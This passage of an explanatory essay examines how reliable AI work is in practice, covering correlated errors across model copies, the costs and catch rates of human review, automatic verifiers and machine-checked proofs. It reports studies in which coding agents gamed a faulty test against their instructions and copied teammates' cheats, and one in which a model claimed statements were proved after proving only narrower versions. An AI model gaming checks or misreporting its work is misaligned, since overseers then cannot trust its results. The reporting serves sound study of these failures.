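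*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found that models tend to make the same mistakes. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. If 15 models were each right 80 percent of the time and made their errors independently, a majority vote would be right 99.6 percent of the time. Shared mistakes may not explain the whole shortfall, because weaker models may have outvoted the best one. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote often failed to select it.

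All three studies used multiple-choice questions or something close to them. An agent doing office work can fail in many more ways, so two agents' errors might overlap less. But their errors might overlap more if both agents read the same misleading document. A firm can find out only by giving both agents the same tasks and counting how often both fail on the same one.

Reliability engineers use the term common-cause failure when several components fail together because they share a flaw. Suppose a pump fails once in 1,000 times it is needed, and so does a backup pump of the same design. If their failures are independent, both will fail once in a million times. But if one failure in ten comes from something that disables both pumps, such as a bad batch of seals, both will fail about once in 10,000 times. The backup then adds one nine of reliability instead of three, and a third identical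 pump would add almost nothing.

Two checks can also share a flaw because they rely on the same information. Kelly and Boring describe a cancer patient's radiation treatment in November 1991, when a physicist picked up the wrong patient's chart and programmed the machine from it. The physicist and a doctor then confirmed that the machine's settings matched the chart. The mistake came to light when an onlooker asked how long the treatment would last. The doctor said about a minute and a half, the physicist said more than 400 seconds, and the disagreement made the doctor look at the chart again. The question exposed the mistake because the doctor's answer did not come from the chart. Similarly, a second model that rereads the same wrong invoice will probably approve it, while one that compares the payment with the original order may catch the error.

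### One flaw in every copy

A company that automates a job usually runs many copies of one model. Suppose 1,000 clerks receive a new tax form and each has a 1 percent chance of misreading it. About ten will misread it. If 1,000 copies of one AI receive the form and the model has a 1 percent chance of misreading it, usually none of the copies will, but one time in 100 they all will. The average number of errors is ten in both cases. The company can easily correct the work of ten clerks, but it may not survive all 1,000 copies filing wrong tax returns at once.

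A mistake made by a few clerks is easier to notice than one made by every copy of an AI model, because the clerks' work differs from their colleagues'. Copies of a model do not behave identically, since agents often get different results when they repeat a task. A shared flaw may therefore affect only some copies, but it can still cause clusters of failures, as when seven Waymo cars drove into closed lanes on one day.

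Companies that buy different models can still reject the same applicants. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm chose a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. Even with 20 firms, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3 percent if the firms had chosen interviewees at random. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, and the simulation did not include human recruiters, who may also reject the same people. But an applicant whom the models misjudge would have little chance of finding a firm that judges differently.

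Agents that work together can also pick up bad behaviour from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating in a way their instructions forbade. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid varied what each agent could see of its teammates' work. Among agents running one OpenAI model, 7 percent cheated when working alone. In teams, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, compared with 4 percent when the record held only honest work.

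The cheat spread even when a reviewer rejected it. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents that then saw the cheats in the record also cheated. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Nothing in these networks marked any work as accepted. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 percent to 30 percent within three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the other agents.

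When honest agents in the networks posted warnings about the faulty test, 12 percent of agents cheated after three rounds, compared with 30 percent without warnings. Warnings helped much less once the record included an accepted cheat, and 82 percent of agents in that experiment still cheated. Behavior also varied greatly by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials. Vaid notes that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, since another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI one.

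The experiments involved cheating rather than honest mistakes, and the agents had an unusually strong reason to copy, because every correct solution failed the faulty test. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, which all involved programming. The results are therefore direct evidence that rule-breaking can spread, but only indirect evidence about other errors. Still, an agent that uses another agent's accepted work as a guide could adopt a wrong figure or a bad method in the same way. The experiments also show that an agent's error rate when tested alone can be a very poor estimate of its error rate in a team.

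### Shared mistakes among people, and shared repairs

People's errors are also correlated, because a badly written procedure can mislead everyone who follows it and a night shift can tire the whole crew. Kelly and Boring list the contributing causes that 40 inspection teams found after incidents at nuclear plants. Management and organisation appeared in 83 percent of the reports, procedures in 65 percent, training in 40 percent and problems with individuals in 38 percent.

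People also talk each other out of their doubts, or never raise them. Kelly and Boring describe a case from November 1992 in which a radioactive source came loose from its equipment and stayed inside a cancer patient after treatment. A doctor and three technologists knew that a radiation alarm was flashing in the room, but they took it for a malfunction and reset it, and nobody used the available portable meter. The source stayed in her body for almost four days, and she died the day after it fell out. The regulator's medical consultant judged the radiation a probable contributing cause. If each of the four had independently had a 10 percent chance of dismissing the alarm, all four would have dismissed it only once in 10,000 alarms.

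Nuclear analysts raise their estimate of the chance of a second error when the same crew acts again soon afterwards, in the same place and with no new information. In the handbook method that Kelly and Boring teach, if one person fails, the chance that a heavily dependent colleague also fails is halfway between the colleague's usual rate and certainty. If two people each miss 10 percent of errors, the second misses 55 percent of the errors the first missed, so together they miss 5.5 percent. Two AI checks with the same individual miss rates and a correlation of 0.5 would also miss 5.5 percent. Replacing a pair of human checkers with a pair of models may therefore lose less independence than it seems.

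Faults shared by every copy of an AI also have an advantage, because the developer can find them sooner and fix them in all the copies at once. A clerk who handles 10,000 cases a year meets a one-in-100,000 problem about once a decade and may not recognise it. A thousand copies of an AI, each doing the same work as the clerk, meet it 100 times a year, so if anyone notices the resulting errors, the developer will quickly have examples to learn from. Human workers improve with practice, but only to a point. Panko cites the nuclear handbook's finding that workers with more than six months' experience make at best half as many errors as newcomers, and that further experience hardly helps.

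This advantage depends on the correction working. Waymo's cars kept entering closed freeway lanes after the company had updated all of them. An update can also give every copy a new flaw on the same day. A company can limit that risk by updating a few copies first and comparing their work with the others'. But if a problem arises once in 100,000 cases, ten updated copies working at a clerk's pace would need about three years to have a 95 percent chance of encountering it.

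## When human review costs more than it saves

A firm whose AI makes too many errors to work alone can pay people to check its output. The fourth premise of the nines argument is that such checks cannot cheaply make up for missing nines. Whether human review can do so depends on how much each check costs and what share of errors it catches. In experiments, reviewers have often taken longer and caught fewer errors than they believed, although the evidence on time is changing quickly as AI improves.

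### What a reviewed task costs

Suppose a review costs *v* per task and catches a share *d* of the AI's errors, and a person redoes every task that fails it. The other symbols are those of the break-even formula: *H* and *c* are the costs per task of a person and the AI, *q* and *e* are their error rates, and *L* is the cost of an undetected error. Ignoring the few mistakes people make when they redo a task, a reviewed task costs on average

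*c* + *v* + *edH* + *e*(1 − *d*)*L*

Reviewed AI work is at least as accurate as human work when *e*(1 − *d*) is at most *q*, where *e* is the AI's error rate, *d* is the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and *q* is the human error rate. If people get 1 percent of tasks wrong and reviewers catch 80 percent of the AI's errors, an AI with a 5 percent error rate matches human accuracy after review. Review then adds about 0.7 of a nine of reliability, because one error in five gets through.

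Suppose a review costs $20 for the earlier task, which costs $50 by hand and $1 by AI. If the AI gets 10 percent of tasks wrong, a reviewed task costs $25 before any undetected errors: $1 for the AI, $20 for the review and $4 for redoing the 8 percent of tasks that fail review. This is half the price of a person, but 2 percent of the results are wrong instead of 1 percent. Counting errors, reviewed automation is cheaper only if an error costs less than $2,500. If the AI gets 1 percent wrong, a reviewed task costs $21.40 and only 0.2 percent of results are wrong, so reviewed automation is cheaper however much an error costs.

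The firm could also skip the review. Catching an error saves *L*, but redoing the work costs *H*, so review pays for itself when *ed*(*L* − *H*) is greater than *v*. The table compares all three options by the cost of one error.

| AI error rate | AI alone is cheapest | Reviewed AI is cheapest | A person is cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | under $300 | $300 to $2,500 | over $2,500 |
| 5% | under $550 | over $550 | never |
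| 1% | under $2,550 | over $2,550 | never |
| 0.1% | under $25,050 | over $25,050 | never |

In this example, review lowers the reliability that high-stakes work requires from two nines to 1.3. Even with review, an AI below 1.3 nines ends up costing more than a person once errors are expensive enough, no matter how cheap the review is. Above that level, review can save much more than it costs. If an error costs $50,000 and the AI gets 1 percent of tasks wrong, a $20 review prevents about $400 of expected losses.

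The results change if checking means redoing the work. A reviewer can confirm a quotation in seconds by opening the cited page, but may have to repeat a whole valuation to check it. If a review costs as much as the task itself, $50, the AI with a 10 percent error rate costs $55 per task and still makes twice as many errors as a person. The AI with a 1 percent error rate costs $51.40. Using that AI without review is cheaper unless an error costs more than $6,300. A firm that does pay for review gets more accuracy but saves no labour.

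### How long checking takes

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which presents an OpenAI benchmark whose tasks include legal and financial work, provides one estimate of *v*. It reports that a task takes 404 minutes on average and that assessing an AI's version takes 109 minutes, or 27 percent as long. GPT-5 produced its version in about 4.5 minutes, 90 times as fast as an expert, but graders preferred it to the expert's work only 39 percent of the time. If an expert reviews every version and redoes the other 61 percent from scratch, the average task takes 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5 percent of comparisons, the expert would have finished sooner without AI.

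That calculation can understate the speedup, because a version that loses to an expert's may need only small repairs. When other experts rated GPT-5's losing work, they most often called it acceptable but weaker. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) therefore gives a range. At its upper end, where repairs take no time, GPT-5 would make the work 3.56 times as fast. Even a perfect model that answered instantly would reach at most 3.7 times if experts still spent 109 minutes on each review. Newer models fall within these limits. OpenAI later reported that GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9 percent of the time, which gives a speedup of about 1.7 times under the original formula. All these figures assume that the reviewer never approves a bad version.

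The best-known trial of AI assistance found that it slowed programmers down. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 programmers listed real tasks on large software projects they had worked on for five years on average, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each of 246 tasks. The programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI (95 percent confidence interval, 2 to 39 percent). They had expected it to save 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 percent.

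Becker and colleagues identified low reliability as one of five likely causes of the slowdown. The programmers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9 percent of their time, so checking slowed them down but was not the only thing that did. They also knew their projects very well and held the code to high standards, which made the AI less useful to them.

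The result is fragile because the trial had only 16 programmers. Lijo reanalysed the data with a method suited to small groups, and the confidence interval just included zero. The trial also cannot show how often AI helped, because nobody did the same task with and without AI. Lijo calculated that the data are consistent with AI saving time on anywhere from 3 to 82 percent of the tasks.

The trial is no longer a guide to current tools. METR (2026) ran a follow-up from August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten programmers from the original trial worked 18 percent faster with AI, and the new recruits worked 4 percent faster, though both confidence intervals included zero. Between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI, and others refused to take part. METR therefore thinks the true gain was probably larger. *Assessing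 heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on the tasks programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

Later evidence points to much bigger gains. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that this implies more than a doubling of each researcher's output if the new code is as good as the old, though not all of Kwa's colleagues at METR agree. Nobody has compared the quality of the two. If reviewers are letting more mistakes through, the company will lose part of that gain when it has to deal with them later.

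In medicine, the savings vary with the task. AI drafts cut the time clinicians at a large New York health system took to answer a patient's message by 7 percent, or about 20 seconds, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that the clinicians used only 19.4 percent of the drafts, and that the AI also wrote drafts for the 80 percent of messages that received no reply. Dartmouth researchers analysed 146,000 messages and found that correcting an AI draft can take a doctor longer than writing the reply from scratch, according to C4TBH. But doctors who work with one of the researchers said drafts save them about 25 percent of their time on shorter messages, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*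 (2026).

Extra time can also improve accuracy. In a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues, which Lijo cites, doctors who could consult GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case and scored 6.5 percent higher on clinical reasoning.

### How many errors reviewers catch

People often accept a machine's answer without looking for evidence against it, a tendency called automation bias. In a 2010 review of studies in aviation, medicine and the military, Parasuraman and Manzey attributed this bias to how people allocate their attention, according to the summary in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026).

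Biro and colleagues measured something very close to *d* in 2025. They gave 20 primary care doctors 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. For each error, 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to correct it adequately, so only 25 to 35 percent caught it. Doctors sent 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts unchanged, and 75 percent of the doctors considered the drafts safe, Epocrates reports. They missed omissions about as often as false statements, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026).

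Wrong suggestions from a computer can mislead specialists too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists fell from 80 to 20 percent. Clinicians did better in a study of heart recordings cited in *Black Box Warning*, where they accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases.

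| Work checked | Share of errors caught | Nines supplied by review | Highest AI error rate that review would cut to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to patients | 25 to 35% | 0.1 to 0.2 | 1.3 to 1.5% |
| Mammograms, inexperienced radiologists | 20% | 0.1 | 1.2% |
| Mammograms, very experienced radiologists | 46% | 0.3 | 1.8% |
| Heart recordings | 75% | 0.6 | 4% |

None of these reviewers reached the 80 percent assumed in the cost example. If people get 1 percent of tasks wrong and reviewers do as badly as the doctors reading messages, the AI's unreviewed work has to be almost as accurate as a person's. The experiments on messages and mammograms were simulations, and a doctor might read more carefully when a real patient could come to harm. But more than a fifth of the AI's answers in both experiments were wrong, far more than a firm would accept in practice.

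Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases after 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. All could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, but the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases for half the doctors. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the others after adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Consulting the AI was optional, but about 70 percent of the doctors did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

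Two studies of pathologists seem more reassuring. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found that doctors adopted a harmful AI error in only 0.2 percent of assessments. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), wrong advice overturned a correct judgment in about 7 percent of assessments. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting judgments less accurate. Both percentages count every assessment, including those where the AI was right. An AI that is rarely wrong will rarely mislead even people who readily believe it, so both percentages can be low even if *d* is low.

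A worker who checks too little can look productive. Lijo recalculated the results of an experiment in which management consultants did a task that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5 percent of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some guidance on using it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60 percent of the time. The AI was worth using only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes.

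### When the reviewer makes the work worse

The cost formula also leaves out correct answers that reviewers change to wrong ones, which matters most when the AI is better than the person checking it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 percent of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision.

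The researchers measured each difference with Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance (*g* = −0.54).

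In one set of experiments, adding human judgment made an AI more accurate at one task and less accurate at another. When identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent, so adding people cut the AI's error rate from 27 to 10 percent, a gain of 0.4 nines. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent, so adding people raised the AI's error rate from 27 to 31 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule the AI.

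Most of those experiments predate generative AI, but the pattern has persisted. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. Human-AI combinations again beat people alone (0.53) and did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (−0.35), though only 171 results allowed the second comparison. The results are similar in medicine, where doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in any of the three randomised trials from 2024 to 2026 that *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews.

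These averages don't justify removing human reviewers. The experiments varied a good deal, and they measured overall performance, so a reviewer who spoils ten trivial answers and stops one disaster would count as a failure. But the averages do suggest that a firm should measure its AI's performance with and without review before assuming that review adds any nines.

### Why rarer errors are harder to catch

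So far *d* has been a fixed number, but it will probably fall as the AI improves. One reason is that careful checking stops being worth the time. Lijo models a check as a search in which the chance of missing an error falls exponentially as the reviewer keeps looking. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to deal with if it gets through. If the AI gets 10 percent of tasks wrong, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each and will catch 92 percent of the errors. At 1 percent, the reviewer should spend less than a minute on each task and will catch 15 percent of the errors.

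The final error rate is 0.85 percent in both cases. In this model, better AI makes the work faster but no more accurate until the AI's own error rate drops below 0.85 percent, at which point the reviewer should stop checking. When the AI gains a nine of reliability, it mostly replaces one that the reviewer used to supply. This is efficient if the reviewer has an accurate estimate of the AI's error rate and cares about all the harm an error causes.

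A reviewer who overestimates the AI will check too little. Lijo tested this on AI reviewers that could look up each of the nine figures behind a financial brief. With the correct estimate that 30 percent of the briefs contained an error, they let no wrong figure through. When told that the rate was 3 percent, they looked up seven fewer figures on average, and 22.5 percent of the briefs went out with an error. All the errors they missed were in figures they hadn't looked up. People may behave differently, but the consultants' results fit the same pattern.

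A reviewer may also gain too little from being careful. Suppose careful checking takes $10 worth of effort and catches 80 percent of errors, and the firm pays a bonus for each correct result. If the AI gets 10 percent wrong, checking raises the chance of a bonus by eight percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $125 to justify the effort. If the AI gets 0.1 percent wrong, the bonus has to be at least $12,500, because a reviewer who approves everything will collect it 99.9 percent of the time. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that under any scheme that rewards only the accuracy of the results, the necessary pay grows without limit as errors become rarer. The proof assumes that reviewers weigh only money and effort, not professional pride or the fear of losing a licence.

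Even motivated people often miss things that rarely appear. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who labelled images missed more targets when targets were rarer. In one experiment where 10 percent of the images contained a target, individuals missed more than half of them. Taking a majority vote made this worse, since most voters were making the same kind of mistake. People reviewing an AI with three nines of reliability would have an error to find in only one of every 1,000 tasks.

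A fall in *d*, the share of errors that reviewers catch, can cancel a small improvement in the AI but not a large one. Suppose an AI gets 10 percent of tasks wrong and reviewers catch 80 percent of those errors, so 2 percent of results are wrong. If the AI's error rate halves to 5 percent and the reviewers relax until they catch only half the errors, 2.5 percent of results are wrong and the firm is worse off. If the AI's error rate instead falls to 1 percent, at most 1 percent of results will be wrong even if the reviewers catch nothing, unless they change correct answers to wrong ones.

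An increase in volume can also outweigh a gain in accuracy. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a government agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the agency's error rate, the number of harmful approvals rises by half.

### Ways to improve review

A firm can save money by checking a random sample of tasks instead of all of them. A 5 percent sample catches at most 5 percent of errors, so it adds almost nothing to reliability, but it can show whether checking every task is still worthwhile. In the example with $20 reviews and $50,000 errors, full review costs more than it saves once the AI's error rate falls below 0.05 percent. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is that low would take about 6,000 sampled tasks without an error, at a cost of $120,000, and more if the auditors miss errors. Sampling is much cheaper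 when errors cost less. In Lijo's experiment, review saved money only at error rates above 4.5 percent, so 140 briefs without an error were more than enough to show that it wasn't worth its price.

Planting known errors addresses both weak incentives and inattention. If 5 percent of the tasks that reviewers see contain a planted error, and reviewers earn a bonus for each one they catch, the bonus in the earlier example needs to be only $250, however accurate the AI becomes. The firm can also estimate *d* directly. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 71 and 87 percent. Yin and colleagues proved that such a scheme can sustain effort at a finite cost, though their proof assumes idealised reviewers. The image-labelling experiments suggest that more frequent targets would also reduce misses but increase false alarms. The planted errors have to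 resemble the AI's own, or reviewers will learn to find only the planted ones, and the firm has to remove any planted errors that reviewers miss.

Showing reviewers the evidence behind an answer should make checking faster and better. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. In the study, 46 doctors, mostly dermatologists, answered questions alone and then saw an AI's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 71 to 83 percent, as they corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

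The sources helped when the AI was right and did harm when it was wrong. Among doctors who answered correctly and then saw a wrong answer from the AI, 23 of 25 kept their own answer if they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but only 8 of 23 did if they thought at least one source supported it. The numbers are small, and questions with misleading sources may have been harder. But other experiments have also found that explanations are an unreliable safeguard. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing doctors the model's reasoning did not reduce the harm from its biased answers. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations in their first analysis, but in their second, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Evidence probably helps most when it settles the question, as a bank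 statement does for a payment, and least when the reviewer has to interpret it.

The remaining approach is to review only actions that could do serious harm. Many agents instead ask permission so often that people stop reading the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

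Limiting what an agent can access makes most approval requests unnecessary. Anthropic found that running its coding agent Claude Code in a sandbox cut approval requests by 84 percent, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). That figure doesn't show whether users examine the remaining requests more carefully. Experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), so some may be replacing routine approval with closer attention to the work as a whole.

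Selective review can save a lot of money. Suppose review costs $20 per task, errors cost $50,000 in 5 percent of a firm's tasks and $500 in the rest, and the AI gets 1 percent of each wrong. Reviewing only the tasks with $50,000 errors costs an average of $1 per task and prevents about 84 percent of the losses that full review would. Pal and Bhattacharya use the same idea in their cost model, which sends any decision above a set value to a person. This works only if the firm can recognise which step is consequential. If an agent picks the wrong supplier's record early in a task, when nothing seems to be at stake, the person who later approves the payment may have no reason to object, because the invoice is valid and the amount is plausible.

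## Checks that need no human

An automatic check usually costs little to run and, unlike a human reviewer, applies the same standard to the ten-thousandth output as to the first. If it distinguishes right outputs from wrong ones, a firm can discard the wrong ones and have the AI try again, so even an unreliable AI can produce reliable work. For such jobs, the fourth premise, that checks cannot cheaply substitute for missing nines, is false. But most automatic checks let some wrong outputs through, which limits how many nines they can add.

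### How much a verifier adds

A verifier is any procedure that accepts or rejects an output. Suppose an AI is right with probability *p*, and the verifier accepts every right output and a share *f* of the wrong ones. This share is its false-accept rate. A fraction *p* of all attempts are then right and accepted, and a fraction (1 − *p*)*f* are wrong and accepted. If the AI simply retries whatever the verifier rejects, the probability that an accepted output is right is

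*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

| AI's success rate | Accepted work that is right, *f* = 1% | *f* = 10% | *f* = 50% | Attempts per accepted output, *f* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% | 98.9% | 94.7% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 99.0% | 90.9% | 66.7% | 2.0 |
| 10% | 91.7% | 52.6% | 18.2% | 9.2 |

A verifier that accepts 1 percent of wrong outputs raises an AI's reliability from one nine to almost three, and requires about one extra attempt for every ten tasks. A weaker AI needs a much stricter verifier. To reach three nines, an AI that is right 90 percent of the time needs a verifier that accepts at most about one wrong output in 110, while an AI that is right 10 percent of the time needs one that accepts at most about one in 9,000.

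A verifier also does harm when it rejects correct outputs. If it accepts only half of them, the accepted work is as unreliable as if *f* were twice as high. The AI may also run out of attempts. In an example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), a coding agent had one attempt at each software problem. Screening its work with an AI judge lowered the share of problems it solved from 32.5 to 25.1 percent, because the judge rejected some correct solutions.

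The formula also assumes that the AI has the same chance of success on every task. Suppose instead that it always succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and always fails on the rest, and that *f* is 1 percent. With one attempt per task, 99.9 percent of accepted work is right. With up to ten attempts, the figure falls to 98.9 percent. Attempts need a limit, because without one, a wrong answer to every impossible task eventually gets through and the figure falls to 90 percent.

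*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports this pattern when models wrote short programs and ordinary tests checked them. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts. On the hard ones, further attempts were more likely to produce wrong programs that passed. If a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared, even when computing was free. If the harm was great enough, the best limit was zero.

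### Visible and silent failures

A script that collects prices from 1,000 web pages might work on 90 percent of them. If it stops with an error message on the other 100, a person can look up those prices without checking the rest. If it records the delivery charge as the price on those 100 pages, the wrong numbers look like all the others, and someone has to check all 1,000 to find them. The script has one nine of reliability in both cases, but it saves much work only if its failures are visible. In the formula, *f* is 0 when the script fails visibly and 1 when it fails silently.

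Someone still has to be available to deal with visible failures, and retrying won't help if a page has a new layout that the script can't read. But visible failures do much less damage in a long process than hidden ones, because a script that stops at step three can't pass a wrong number on to step four.

A designer can often make silent failures visible. For example, the script could stop whenever a price differs from last week's by more than half. This would catch most delivery charges but miss a wrong price close to the old one, so *f* would fall, but not to zero.

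### Machine-checked mathematics

Mathematics has the best automatic checks. A person or an AI can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. Mathematicians can trust the theorems that pass this check even if most of the AI's attempts fail.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an internal model. They covered 372 groups of results, from about 4,000 problems given to the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). That yield of about 9 percent would be very poor for an AI working unchecked, but it is very useful if a reliable check separates the successes from the failures. Lean can only have done part of that sorting, because about 45 percent of the papers came with Lean code, according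 to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians who use Lean.

The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had Lean code. Three withdrawals among roughly 400 unchecked papers is less than 1 percent, but that counts only errors found within a day.

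A proof checker does not verify that the formal statement matches what its author intended. Xena illustrates this with a plausible Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so setting *a*, *b* and *c* to zero makes the statement false. Someone would notice this mistake because no proof of the statement could pass. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof can pass and the result looks stronger than it is.

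In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem posed in 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. A reader who sees that the paper comes with Lean code could easily assume that Lean has checked the whole result.

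Checking a statement is usually much easier than checking a proof, but it can still take a lot of work. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest definitions.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the proof OpenAI wrote in ordinary language. If the formal statement is right, the Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but it does not show that the written argument is sound. That matters to anyone who wants to reuse the written argument.

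AI can help with the translation if something prevents it from changing the claim. *KAPPA* (Wang, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that translates the proofs in statistics papers into Lean and compares each statement with the paper before trying to prove it. In three published papers with known errors, the system found every error at the step named in the later correction. When the same model used Lean without this system, it reported some statements as proved after proving only narrower versions.

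The checker can also have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. The proof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. The developers say they released a fix an hour after receiving a report of the bug (quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*). A separately written checker did not have that bug. But according to Lean's release notes (2026), it had an unrelated one, and Kumar demonstrated that a single proof could exploit both. Two independent checkers rarely accept the same false proof by accident, but they give little protection against a person or an AI searching for bugs in both.

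De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now comes with four additional kernels. Claude wrote one of them under close human supervision and proved that its checking rules are consistent. A proof that passes all of these kernels is probably the most reliable output any AI system can currently deliver.

### Software tests

Software tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, so they can miss behaviour that nobody thought to test. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a change to how Django, a tool for building websites, handles special characters. The developers' tests checked the function that converts those characters but not the code that later uses the result to process links. A version that left out a necessary change to the link code therefore passed every test.

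Tests also don't measure some qualities that software maintainers care about. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, nearly all of which had passed the tests in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed. METR adjusted that figure for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they accepted only 68 percent of human-written changes that the projects had adopted.

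Some of the rejected changes had passed the tests even though they failed to fix the problem or broke something else. Others were only badly written, so the rejections do not mean that half the changes were wrong. The agents, none newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, also had no chance to respond to comments as a human programmer would.

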